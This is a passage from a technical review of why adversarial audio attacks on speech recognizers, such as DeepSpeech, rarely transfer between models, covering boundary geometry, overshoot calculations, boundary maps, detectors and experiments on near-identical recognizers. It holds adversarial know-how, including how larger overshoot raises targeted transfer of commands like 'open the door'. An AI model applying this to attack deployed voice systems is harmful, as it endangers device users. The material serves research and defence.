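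In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary itself. Starting from a correctly classified image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random directions between these and measured how the boundary curved where those directions met it.

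At every boundary point examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved more in the directions an attack would use than in random ones, so a test with random directions would underestimate the curvature an attacker encounters. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them, flattened the boundary. The training method affected the curvature more than the model's architecture or accuracy did.

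The distances to the boundary grew smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, except in occasional places where the boundary was much further away. This boundary seems smoother than the "sharply wavy" one that Guo and colleagues ascribe to speech models, but these networks classify small photographs. Networks trained from different random starting points also had similar amounts of curvature, though they may not curve in the same places.

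### Matching bumps and different bumps

For transfer, the places matter more than the amount. Write *d<sub>A</sub>* and *d<sub>B</sub>* for the distances at which A's and B's boundaries lie from the recording in the direction of the attack. An example that goes past A's boundary by an overshoot *m* ends at a distance *d<sub>A</sub>* + *m*, so it also crosses B's boundary if

$$m \geq d_B - d_A$$

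Now split each distance into a smooth part and a bump. Let the smooth parts differ by a constant shift *s*, and call the bumps *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>*. The condition becomes

$$m \geq s + r_B - r_A$$

The bumps cancel and *s* is zero when the two models have identical jagged boundaries, and only *s* matters when both boundaries are flat. Roughness can prevent transfer only if the bumps differ between the models by more than the overshoot, which can't be determined by measuring the roughness of A's boundary alone.

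Tramèr and colleagues constructed two smooth models that share no adversarial examples. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A linear boundary is flat and a quadratic one is a simple curved surface. Both classifiers were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of the adversarial examples made on one fooled the other. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the pair had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Only the quadratic classifier could use this clue, because it can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product identifies the digit. After retraining, small changes still fooled each classifier, but the changes that fooled one didn't fool the other. The attacks failed to transfer because the classifiers relied on different features, not because their boundaries were irregular.

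On handwritten digits, the gap between the surrogate's and the target's boundaries was small compared with how far the attack overshot. Tramèr and colleagues moved each image in the direction of an attack in steps of 0.05 until the model's answer changed. For a pair of neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the target's was 0.32 nearer or further. When the target had been adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63. The attack moved the image by 5, so it overshot the surrogate's boundary by about 3.4, more than five times the larger gap. Bumps in the boundary would have to be very large to change the outcome of an attack that overshoots this far.

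These are averages, so a few images could have gaps much larger than the average of 0.32. The gaps were also much wider when the surrogate was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this was because of how they split the task among its ten digits.

How far past the decision boundary an attacker may move also determines how many different attacks two models can share. Tramèr and colleagues prove that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with a given gradient. If an attacker may move ten times the distance to the boundary, α can be as low as 0.1, and up to 100 perpendicular directions can work. In one pair of networks, they found an average of 44 such directions per image, 25 of which also fooled the target. In a pair of convolutional networks, a type commonly used for images, they found 15, and only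 2 of them transferred. Yet a single step along the gradient transferred about 68% of the time in that second pair, so a good transfer rate for the best direction is a poor guide to how many other attacks the models share.

Bumps in the decision boundary matter when an attack stops just past it. An attacker looks for a direction in which model A's boundary is unusually close. Suppose the boundaries of A and B have independent bumps with a spread of 0.3, and she finds a dent 0.6 deep in A's. Because the bumps are independent, B's boundary will be about 0.6 further away on average in that direction, even if there is no overall shift between the models. The better an optimizer is at finding A's dents, the more its smallest successful changes depend on details specific to A.

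Liu and colleagues' plot shows a small hole inside the region where VGG-16 recognized the anemone fish. VGG-16 failed to recognize the fish there, and none of the other four networks had the same hole. An attack that stopped in the hole would fool only VGG-16. They suggest that this partly explains why their smallest changes transferred so badly. This is plausible, but a gap between different models' boundaries would also keep small changes from transferring, even if the boundaries were smooth, and one hole in one plane isn't enough to estimate how common holes are.

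*Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) notes that researchers had mostly studied the boundary of one model at a time and rarely how the boundaries of several models relate. Judging by the condition for transfer, predicting which attacks transfer requires knowing that relation.

### Smoothing the surrogate and smoothing the target

Demontis and colleagues proposed a measure that comes closer to it. They train the surrogate several times on different samples of the same kind of data and calculate how much its loss at a given point varies between the versions:

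$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[L^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}[L]\right)^2$$

where the averages run over the training samples. Although they describe it as the variability of the loss landscape, *V* compares different models at one point, so it measures mismatch between siblings. A jagged loss that came out the same in every training run would have a *V* of zero.

They tested *V* on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s and on detectors of malicious Android apps. They trained a strongly regularized version of each type of classifier, with a heavy penalty on complicated solutions, and a weakly regularized one. Surrogates with a lower *V*, mostly the strongly regularized ones, gave better transfer on average. Transfer also tended to be better when the surrogate's and target's gradients were more closely aligned. Attacks on the weakly regularized surrogates could succeed with smaller changes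 to the input, which is consistent with those surrogates having nearby irregularities in their decision boundaries that the target doesn't share.

Regularizing the target tends to shrink its gradient, which makes it harder to fool with either direct or transferred attacks. Smoothing therefore helps the attacker only when it is applied to the surrogate. The random noise that Guo and colleagues added at each step acts on the surrogate. Latent Jacobian regularization applies a smoothing penalty to the internal layers of a speech recognizer.

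Another experiment by Adam and colleagues happens to separate the two effects. They paired networks whose gradients had a size of 0.1 with networks whose gradients were larger, using ten pairs for each size, and tested examples from each network on the other.

| Gradient size of the second network | Made on the first, tried on the second | Made on the second, tried on the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 82% |
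| 1.0 | 83% | 56% |
| 3.0 | 78% | 28% |
| 5.0 | 76% | 18% |
| 7.0 | 77% | 14% |

Adam and colleagues conclude that differences in gradient size at least partly explain why attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. In each row below the first, the network with the larger gradient is the easier target, as the formula predicts. But in the last column, the target is always the network with a gradient of 0.1 and only the surrogate changes. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out of the formula, so the fall from 82% to 14% must have another cause. The alignment, which they didn't measure for these pairs, may have worsened, or networks with steep gradients may also be rougher and make poor surrogates for the reason Demontis and colleagues give. In the middle column, the target's gradient grows fourteenfold but transfer doesn't improve. The attack's limit was unusually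 large, so transfer there may have been near its maximum from the start.

### Fifty units that all have to be right

In speech, one wrong phoneme can spoil a targeted attack, as in the attempt to turn "old" into "end". If the transcript depends on *T* decoding units (frames, phonemes, characters or words), and each crosses the target's boundary independently with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability

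$$P = p^T$$

This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that the gap between two models' boundaries, *d<sub>B</sub>* − *d<sub>A</sub>*, varies independently from unit to unit and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so that B is on average no harder to fool than A. If the attacker overshoots A's boundary by the same amount *m* in every unit, each unit crosses B's boundary with probability Φ(*m*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One second of audio at DeepSpeech's 50 frames a second gives *T* = 50, and the attack succeeds only if all 50 units cross, which has probability Φ(*m*/σ)⁵⁰.

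| Units | Overshoot 1σ | Overshoot 2σ | Overshoot 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10, independent | 18% | 79% | 99% |
| 50, independent | 0.02% | 32% | 93% |
| 50, correlation 0.5 | 22% | 70% | 96% |

For 50 independent units, the attack goes from almost certain to fail to almost certain to succeed as the success rate of a single unit rises from 84% to 99.9%. The table can also be used to compare targets. If the attacker's overshoot is three times the spread of the gaps between her surrogate and one target, she succeeds 93% of the time. Against another target with gaps 1.5 times as large, the same overshoot is only twice the spread, and she succeeds 32% of the time. Gaps between perfectly flat boundaries would give the same figures, so a transfer rate near zero is poor evidence of irregular boundaries, and so is a large difference in transfer rate between two similar targets.

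A single weak unit can also ruin an otherwise strong attack. If all 50 units overshoot A's boundary by 3σ, the chance of success is 93%, but it drops to 47% if one of them only just reaches the boundary. An optimizer that lowers the total loss may leave such a unit in place, since the total can be low even when one letter is barely right.

Real units are correlated, because neighbouring frames overlap and the network uses the context of each sound. If B differs from A on one frame of a vowel, it will probably differ on the next. With a correlation of 0.5 between the gaps of any two units, success at 1σ rises from 0.02% to 22% (last row of the table). If all 50 gaps were the same, the units would succeed or fail together, and the figures would be those for a single unit. Counting frames also exaggerates *T* for a CTC model, because many labellings reduce to the same text. Words or phonemes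 may be better units, and they make *T* much smaller. Abdullah and colleagues found that transfer fell from 42% for single digits to 4% for longer sequences of words, which agrees with the product rule at least in direction.

A language model makes the decoder prefer likely word sequences. This may help the attack when the attacker's phrase is ordinary, by correcting a unit that B got wrong, but it can also change a nearly perfect transcript of an unusual phrase to a more common one. In an encoder–decoder model, *p* varies along the transcript because each token depends on the earlier ones. Once the first few words of a familiar phrase are right, *p* may be close to 1 for the rest.

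An untargeted attack needs only one wrong unit, so its chance of success is not the product of the per-unit chances. If each of 50 independent units has a 5% chance of changing on the target model, at least one changes with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A targeted attack whose units each succeed 95% of the time gets all 50 right with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%. Longer recordings contain more units, so they make targeted transfer harder and untargeted transfer easier.

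The number of units can't fully explain why targeted attacks fail to transfer. An image gets only one label, so *T* is 1, yet only 0% to 4% of the targeted examples that Liu and colleagues made on a single classifier transferred. Leaving the correct region is easier than entering one particular region out of 1,000. Even when an untargeted single-step attack made on VGG-16 fooled two classifiers, both gave the same wrong label only 13% to 35% of the time. In speech, each unit has far fewer possible labels (28 in DeepSpeech), so *p* may well be higher than for these images, but the product rule can't be used to determine how much higher.

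## Maps of the decision boundary around a recording

Changing a recording in small steps and noting where the transcript changes gives more direct evidence about the shape of a decision boundary than a transfer rate does. Zong and colleagues did this for two recognizers, DeepSpeech and its successor DeepSpeech2, to detect adversarial examples rather than to explain transfer. Added noise often leaves the transcript of ordinary speech unchanged but often changes the transcript of an adversarial example, so they expected the boundaries around the two kinds of recording to look different.

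### Drawing a map

To draw the surroundings of a recording on paper, Zong and colleagues chose a plane through it in the space of recordings:

1. Transcribe the recording *x* and call the output *y*, whether or not it is correct. For a targeted adversarial example, *y* is the attacker's chosen transcript.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for *y* at *x* and scale it to length 1. Call the result *ḡ*.
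3. Draw a random direction *q̄* of length 1, remove the part of it that points along *ḡ*, and scale the rest to length 1. This gives a direction *p̄* perpendicular to the gradient.
4. Move the recording over a grid of *n* by *n* points in the plane of *ḡ* and *p̄*.
5. At each point, record the loss for *y* and the edit distance between the new transcript and *y*, divided by the length of *y*.

In symbols, the random axis is

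$$\bar p = \frac{\bar q - (\bar q \cdot \bar g)\,\bar g}{\|\bar q - (\bar q \cdot \bar g)\,\bar g\|}$$

and the two maps are

$$M^{\text{loss}}_{i,j} = L(x + s_i \bar p + s_j \bar g,\; y) \qquad M^{\text{edit}}_{i,j} = \frac{\text{edit}\big(f(x + s_i \bar p + s_j \bar g),\; y\big)}{\text{length}(y)}$$

where *f* is the recognizer and the grid coordinates are

$$s_k = -\frac{ns}{2} + \frac{ns\,(k-1)}{n-1}$$

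With *n* = 128 and *s* = 0.07, the coordinates run from −4.48 to 4.48 in steps of about 0.07, and each map takes 16,384 transcriptions.

Suppose the recognizer transcribes the unmodified recording as "power off", which has nine characters including the space. A grid point where it outputs "power of" gets a value of 1/9, or 0.11, and one where it outputs "tower of" gets 2/9, or 0.22. If the original transcript is "turn on airplane mode", with 21 characters, one wrong letter adds only 0.05.

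Wherever the edit distance is zero, the recording is still in the decision region of *y*, so the edge of the zero area is that region's boundary within the plane. The edit-distance map mostly does not show the boundaries between other transcripts. For example, "power of" and "tower off" have different regions, but both are at an edit distance of 0.11 and so have the same colour. The loss map has no sharp edges and shows how quickly *y* becomes less likely.

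The paper doesn't state the units of these distances, but its noise level suggests that the samples run from −1 to 1. On that scale, a four-second recording with an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.05 is a vector of length about 12.6. Moving it a distance of 1 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 22 dB, and moving it to the edge of the map gives 9 dB. An attack at 35 dB would move the recording by 0.22, or about three grid steps, so these maps are rather coarse for studying the quietest attacks.

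### Ordinary, noisy and adversarial recordings

Zong and colleagues used clips shorter than five seconds from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech. For targeted examples, they tried to make the recognizer output one of five commands, such as "power off" or "visit danger dot com". For untargeted ones, they pushed the output towards the correct transcript spelled backwards and stopped when it differed from the correct text by more than 40%. They also tried to make untargeted examples with a single step along the gradient, but this succeeded in only 29% of attempts on DeepSpeech and 39% on DeepSpeech2.

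On both recognizers, a slight change to a targeted example greatly altered the loss and the transcript. The same change to a correctly transcribed ordinary recording had much less effect. The effect on untargeted examples was in between.

To compare many recordings, Zong and colleagues summarized the area around each one with eight numbers. They moved the recording a distance of 1 forwards and backwards along each of the two axes, and measured the change in loss and the normalized edit distance at each of the four points. They also computed these numbers for 150 clips with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01), though they published no maps for noisy recordings. In a two-dimensional projection of the numbers, some noisy clips fell among the ordinary recordings and others among the untargeted examples.

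The maps around ordinary recordings that the recognizer got wrong looked almost the same as those around recordings it got right. A natural mistake is apparently about as secure in its decision region as a correct transcript, quite unlike a targeted adversarial example.

Zong and colleagues also used the eight numbers to detect attacks. They fitted a standard outlier detector to ordinary recordings only, then tested it on 150 recordings of each kind. The table shows how many it flagged as adversarial.

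| Kind of recording | DeepSpeech | DeepSpeech2 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted adversarial | 150 (100%) | 150 (100%) |
| Untargeted adversarial | 120 (80%) | 129 (86%) |
| One-step adversarial | 86 (57%) | 33 (22%) |
| Noisy | 9 (6%) | 8 (5%) |
| Ordinary, transcribed correctly | 4 (3%) | 2 (1%) |
| Ordinary, transcribed wrongly | 6 (4%) | 12 (8%) |

The last three rows show false alarms, 19 out of 450 for DeepSpeech and 22 out of 450 for DeepSpeech2. These rates are low for a test in which half the recordings are attacks, but attacks are much rarer in practice. If one recording in 1,000 were a targeted example and the rest were ordinary speech, a false alarm rate of 2.7% would produce about 27 false alarms for every attack.

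Zong and colleagues attribute the poor results for one-step examples to the simplicity of their detector. Another possible reason is that a one-step attack doesn't search for the smallest change that works, so it is less likely to end up where the transcript is unusually unstable.

### Close to an edge, or near a jagged one

A recording can be fragile just because it is close to the boundary, even if the boundary is smooth. The maps are good evidence that targeted examples are fragile, but much weaker evidence that the boundary is rough, because Zong and colleagues didn't measure the shape of the zero area's edge.

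The attack itself could account for the fragility. Once the recognizer outputs the chosen command, the optimizer runs for another 300 to 350 rounds to make the change quieter. This tends to push the example back towards the edge of the command's region, however smooth that edge is.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Zong and colleagues made a targeted example for DeepSpeech2 that had to keep its target transcription, with fewer than three wrong characters, after steps along both axes of the map. It took 23 minutes to make, compared with an average of 7 for the others. Its maps looked like those of an ordinary recording, even with new random axes. The change to the recording was also much louder, at −11.2 dB on Carlini and Wagner's scale, compared with −20 dB for the comparison set. This is a single example, but it shows that the surroundings of an adversarial recording depend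 on how far inside the region the attacker places it, so the fragility in the other maps is not a fixed property of the recognizer.

The random axis could show more about the boundary's shape. Random directions run almost parallel to a smooth boundary, so a step of 1 along this axis typically moves a four-second recording only about 0.004 closer to a flat boundary. If that step changes the transcript, either the example was already almost touching the boundary or the boundary bends around it. The eight numbers include the result of this step, but the paper gives no averages for it.

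### What a flat slice leaves out

A plane covers only two of the 64,000 dimensions in which a four-second recording can vary. Two areas that look separate on the map may connect outside the plane, and an edge that looks smooth on the map may be jagged in another direction.

The choice of plane also affects how irregular a boundary looks. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) drew the decision regions of image classifiers in planes through pictures with shuffled pixels, and found that they were large and smooth. The same kinds of network had much more intricate regions in planes through three real photographs. The paper also proves that a network whose output varies smoothly enough gives nearly the same output over most of the input space, so a plane far from real data will usually show little structure.

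The speech maps pass through real recordings, but their random axis leads away from anything that sounds like speech and shows little about the directions an attacker would choose. Whisper copes well with random noise, yet *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial changes at 35 to 45 dB badly degraded Whisper's transcripts or made it output a sentence chosen by the attacker.

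Each map shows only one recognizer, which is the main limitation for studying transfer. Zong and colleagues compared kinds of recording, and they computed the gradient axis separately for each model. Maps of DeepSpeech and DeepSpeech2 centred on the same recording would therefore show different planes, and overlaying them would not reveal the distance between the two models' boundaries. The maps provide evidence about fragility near a recording but do not test the mismatch between models.

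### Training the same image classifier twice

Somepalli and colleagues did measure mismatch, for image classifiers. They trained each network several times from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then picked three photographs at random, laid a plane through them, and asked two trained copies to label 2,500 points in it. The agreement between the copies is the share of points that get the same label from both, averaged over 500 planes:

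$$R(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{\#\{x \in S_T : f(x;\theta_1) = f(x;\theta_2)\}}{\#S_T}\right]$$

Here *T* is a set of three photographs, *S<sub>T</sub>* is the set of points in the plane through them, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two copies. The table gives the results for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method.

| Network | Test accuracy | Agreement between copies |
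|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 93.1% | 80.9% |
| Vision transformer | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.0% | 66.5% |

Two copies of ResNet-18 that differ only in their random starting point each classify about 95% of new photographs correctly, but they agree on only about 84% of the points in these planes. Training with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights, raised agreement to 87.2% and barely changed accuracy.

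Convolutional networks of different designs had similar decision regions, whereas the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer differed from them and from each other. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer have very different boundaries despite making similar predictions on test data. The accuracies in the table make it doubtful that the predictions are similar, since two networks that get 95.3% and 75.5% of the test images right can agree on at most about 80% of them.

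Their other main experiment is relevant to whether roughness and mismatch occur together. They varied the width of ResNet-18 and counted the separate regions in each plane, averaging over 1,000 planes. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, the regions broke into many small fragments at a width of about 10, where the network is barely large enough to fit its training data, and agreement between copies fell sharply. At the standard width of 64, the regions were smoother and the copies agreed much more.

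This is the kind of evidence needed to support the account of irregular speech boundaries, because the irregular regions also came out differently each time. But with correct labels, the peak in fragmentation and the dip in agreement were both small. Nobody seems to have tested whether any speech recognizer is near the size at which they occur.

### Measurements on speech recognizers

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have measured two recognizers' boundaries around the same recording in the same directions. Guo and colleagues inferred irregular boundaries from phonemes, and *PhantomSound* inferred gaps from failed boundary searches. In the related field of speaker recognition, *QFA2SR* (2023) suggests that systems with different architectures or acoustic features may learn different boundaries, but it does not measure them either.

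The closest thing to a direct measurement of roughness comes from a defence that Olivier and Raj (2021) describe in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. The defence adds random noise to a recording many times, transcribes each noisy copy, and combines the transcripts by vote. Even with the paper's most stable models and noise 15 dB quieter than the speech, 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts. If all possible transcripts were equally likely, there would have to be more than about 7,000 of them for 100 draws to be all different more often than not. The space around an ordinary recording must therefore contain a very large number of decision regions.

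Smooth boundaries could produce the same result, so it isn't strong evidence for jagged ones. If each of 13 words in a sentence lies close to a flat boundary between two possible outputs, the sentence has 2¹³, or 8,192, possible transcripts. The voting results fit this explanation. Noise of standard deviation 0.01 raised DeepSpeech2's word error rate from 9.7% to 27%. Choosing the most common of 100 whole transcripts left it at 27%, while voting word by word over 16 transcripts lowered it to 20%. The noisy transcripts must have agreed on many individual words even though hardly any two matched throughout.

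A local Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which a network's output can change within a small neighbourhood of an input. It sets a minimum distance to the decision boundary, because the more slowly the output changes, the further the input must move to get a different label. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that computing the constant exactly is intractable, so researchers use estimates and upper bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) found that such bounds matched how often attacks succeeded on small networks that read handwritten digits. *SPLITZ* (2024) found that they varied considerably from one CIFAR-10 image to another.

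Lipschitz constants are harder to bound for large speech models. Many of these models use self-attention, which lets each part of the input influence every other part. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) notes that the usual form of self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole input space. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) derives a bound for a small module that identifies the language from a recognizer's internal features, but it extends the bound to the waveform by assuming that the recognizer's encoder also has a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly a model's output can change, and the output can change quickly even across a flat boundary, so the constant doesn't measure how irregular the boundary is.

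Curvature would be more informative, but it too has been asserted rather than measured. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on the straight-line approximation of the loss. It states that first-order effects dominate at its noise limit of 27 dB, but cites earlier work for the general point and does not measure the curvature of its own recognizers. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) studies the sharpness of a loss surface in speech models, but defines sharpness as how fast the loss rises when the weights change. This does not establish how the loss changes when the recording changes.

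### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would compare at least three recognizers: two copies of one design that differ only in their random starting point, and a third of a different design. It would use perhaps 200 recordings that all three transcribe correctly, with the decoder settings held fixed. For a recording *x* and a direction *u* of length 1, the distance to model A's boundary is

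$$d_A(x,u) = \min\{\,t > 0 : A(x + tu) \neq A(x)\,\}$$

The transcript may change and then change back as the distance from the recording grows, so one would first scan outwards in small steps and then locate the first change more precisely. The scan should cover both random directions and the directions of real attacks on each model. All distances should be measured on the waveform, because recognizers may compute different features from it. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) makes the related point that robustness guarantees mean different things depending on whether the noise is added to the waveform or the features.

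Roughness is then the spread of *d<sub>A</sub>* over directions close to *u*. If the boundary is flat and *u* points straight at it, turning *u* by 10 degrees lengthens the distance by only 1.5%, so much larger variation would indicate bends. Mismatch is most conveniently expressed in decibels:

$$\Delta(x,u) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{d_B(x,u)}{d_A(x,u)}$$

The most useful statistic would be the correlation between model A's bumps and model B's, where the bumps are what remains of each model's distances after subtracting the local average. A correlation near 1 would mean that the models share their irregularities. The theory of irregular boundaries predicts large bumps and a correlation near 0. Small bumps with a large Δ would be evidence against the theory.

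This takes 1.2 million transcriptions per model, with ten directions per recording, 20 neighbours for each direction and 30 transcriptions for each distance. Somepalli and colleagues used 1.25 million points to compare a pair of image classifiers, but transcribing four seconds of speech takes far more computation than labelling a small photograph. A first step that needs less computation would be to draw Zong and colleagues' maps for two recognizers in a single plane that contains both models' gradients. Two recognizers rarely produce the same wrong transcript, so the comparison should use the edit distance between their outputs instead of exact agreement.

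For targeted attacks, one would also need to follow the line from the original recording through the adversarial example and measure the stretch where each model outputs the chosen transcript. On the second model, that stretch may be short, start further from the recording, or not exist.

Testing whether roughness causes mismatch would require changing the roughness. Olivier and Raj fine-tuned DeepSpeech2 on noisy speech for one pass through the data, which lowered its word error rate under noise of standard deviation 0.02 from 63% to 16%. One could fine-tune both copies of a recognizer in the same way and measure all distances before and after. If the boundaries become less rough but stay as far apart as before, roughness did not cause the mismatch.

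## Controlled experiments on near-identical recognizers

Researchers have trained sets of near-identical recognizers, as a study of mismatch would require, but they counted successful attacks instead of measuring distances to a boundary. The first count was zero. An appendix to *The Faults in our ASRs*, the survey by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, reports that targeted attacks didn't transfer even between copies of DeepSpeech with the same architecture, training data, settings and random seed. (The seed is the number from which a program derives its random choices, such as a network's starting weights.)

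### Copies of DeepSpeech

The researchers trained nine copies on LibriSpeech, each from a different seed, to a word error rate of 8%. They then trained nine more with the same seeds, which apparently gave each copy one twin. They took the 98 test recordings that every model transcribed correctly and altered them with Carlini and Wagner's attack to make a surrogate output one of 11 phrases, such as "open the door" or "turn off all the cameras".

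This produced 17,243 adversarial examples, some quiet and barely successful, others louder and transcribed with high confidence. None of them made another copy output the chosen phrase, whether or not the seeds matched. The phrase wasn't even among the other copy's ten most likely transcripts.

A second attack, projected gradient descent, continued after the surrogate had output the phrase, so its examples should lie further inside the phrase's region. It also failed all 239,968 times, by the survey's count. That total omits the 64,293 examples listed for "open the door", so the full number may be 304,261.

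These totals make the evidence look stronger than it is, because many of the examples are successive versions of the same recording with the same phrase. The first attack had at most 98 × 11 = 1,078 different combinations of recording and phrase. The 95% interval for the transfer rate would extend to 0.3% if all of these combinations were independent, and to about 4% if only the recordings were.

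A rate of zero is also weak evidence of how far apart the boundaries were. "Open the door" has 13 characters, including spaces. If each character were correct 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole phrase would be correct in 1% of attempts, or about once in 98 recordings.

The survey also included attacks with easier targets. These attacks aimed for the second or third most likely transcript of the original recording instead of a new phrase. For "Mary had a little lamb", the second most likely transcript might be "Mary belittled a lamb".

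| Chosen transcript | Transfer, quiet examples | Transfer, loud examples | Among the target's ten likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second likeliest | 6.5% | 40% | 68% |
| Third likeliest | 3.0% | 31% | 63% |
| New phrase | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When only a few letters had to change, the louder examples transferred six to ten times as often as the quiet ones, so the copies' boundaries can't be unrelated. One would expect this result if the boundaries were in roughly similar places and the quiet examples crossed one copy's boundary but not the other's. When an attack had to replace the whole sentence, making the change louder didn't help it transfer.

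### Why identical training gives different models

The survey attributes this to the graphics processors (GPUs) on which the copies were trained. It cites earlier work for that explanation and doesn't measure how much the copies differed in their weights or in their transcripts of ordinary audio.

*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that a computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run unless the programmer fixes it.

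Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a discrepancy of only 0.003% in one operation. To find out how training amplifies such errors, they trained two copies of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 identically, except that they changed one starting weight in one copy by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, one copy classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%. By the end of training, both had reached about 90%, but they had become different networks.

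They then trained 100 copies for each source of randomness. Pairs with different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images, compared with 10.5% for pairs that differed only in the rounding order of a GPU library. The one-bit change caused almost as much variation as the other sources, both in the image classifier and in a small recurrent language model.

Fixing the seed achieved little in other experiments too. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), copies with the same starting weights and the same order of training data agreed on at most 93.7% of test images, compared with 93.4% when both differed. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports that the standard deviation of accuracy with fixed seeds was 74% of that with different seeds, so GPU noise accounts for about 55% (0.74²) of the variance. Software can force the operations on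 one type of GPU into a fixed order, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that models trained on different types of GPU can still have similar accuracy but very different predictions.

The timing of a disturbance also matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other noise from training and found that changing a single weight early on reliably made two runs diverge, while the same change later did not. Summers and Dinneen still found nearly the full variation in accuracy when they switched on the randomness after 50 of 500 passes. These results may not conflict, since Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network only once, while Summers and Dinneen kept the noise on until training ended.

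None of these experiments used a speech recognizer, but they make it much less surprising that attacks failed to transfer between recognizers trained with the same seed. A recognizer that shares the surrogate's seed is probably about as different from the surrogate as one trained with another seed, so the same-seed trial adds little to the trial with different seeds.

However, GPU noise doesn't explain why no targeted examples transferred between the speech recognizers, because copies of image classifiers diverge in the same way. In a 2022 follow-up study by Abdullah and colleagues, copies of a small network that read handwritten digits agreed on only 89% of the test images, yet every targeted example transferred between them. Something in the speech recognizers must cause ordinary differences between copies to prevent all transfer.

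### A recognizer small enough to study

The 2022 study tried to find what prevents transfer by removing or replacing one part of a recognizer at a time. The researchers started with DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed. Some changes may still have helped, because a test with a few thousand examples will usually show 0% even after a change raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in ten thousand. They also trained copies of wav2letter, a recognizer without a recurrent network, on LibriSpeech. No attacks transferred there either, so removing the recurrent network is not enough to make attacks transfer between large recognizers.

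They therefore built a recognizer with about 250,000 weights. Its inputs were one-second clips of the spoken digits one to nine from Google's Speech Commands dataset. The recognizer converted MFCC features to character labels using a convolutional layer, which combined the features of neighbouring frames, and a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processed the frames in order and passed information from each one to the next.

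The researchers trained five copies of a recognizer with the same data, settings and seed, so only GPU noise should have made them differ. Using each copy in turn as the surrogate, they altered correctly transcribed clips of spoken digits so that it would transcribe them as each of the other digits. The attack minimized the loss for the chosen digit plus the squared size of the change, with no fixed limit on how loud the change could be. It ran for 500 steps, and they saved a version every 50 steps. They kept only examples that the surrogate transcribed with a confidence above 0.99.

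The researchers tried the resulting 4,050 examples on the other four copies. If each attack had ten saved versions, the examples would come from only about 405 separate attacks, enough to estimate a rate near one half to within about five percentage points. How much the rates would change if someone trained five new copies is unknown.

### The seven conditions

For each condition, Abdullah and colleagues changed one part of the control recognizer and trained five new copies. Accuracy is the average on ordinary inputs, and agreement is how often the copies gave the same output. The researchers give neither figure for the single-label version.

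| Condition | Accuracy | Agreement | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: nine spoken digits | 95% | 92% | 42% |
| Images of digits as input | 93% | 92% | 19% |
| MFCC replaced by trainable layers | 95% | 94% | 60% |
| RNN replaced by a convolutional layer | 94% | 91% | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip | – | – | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 92% | 87% | 19% |
| Sequences of four digits | 95% | 86% | 4% |

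Replacing the character sequence with a single label had the largest effect. The output no longer had to match the digit's name letter by letter, and nearly every attack transferred. The names of the nine digits average four letters, so if each letter were decoded independently, a 42% success rate for whole words would correspond to about 81% per letter.

The version without an RNN still wrote letter by letter, and its transfer rate was 88%, or about 97% per letter. The single-label version kept the RNN and reached 99%. Transfer dropped to 42% when a recognizer had both sequence output and an RNN, so neither was a serious obstacle alone. One possible reason is that an RNN carries a small difference between two copies of a recognizer from one frame to the next. That difference matters little if the recognizer gives the whole clip one label, but it can change a later letter when every letter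 has to be right. The study can't test this explanation because it never changed both parts at once.

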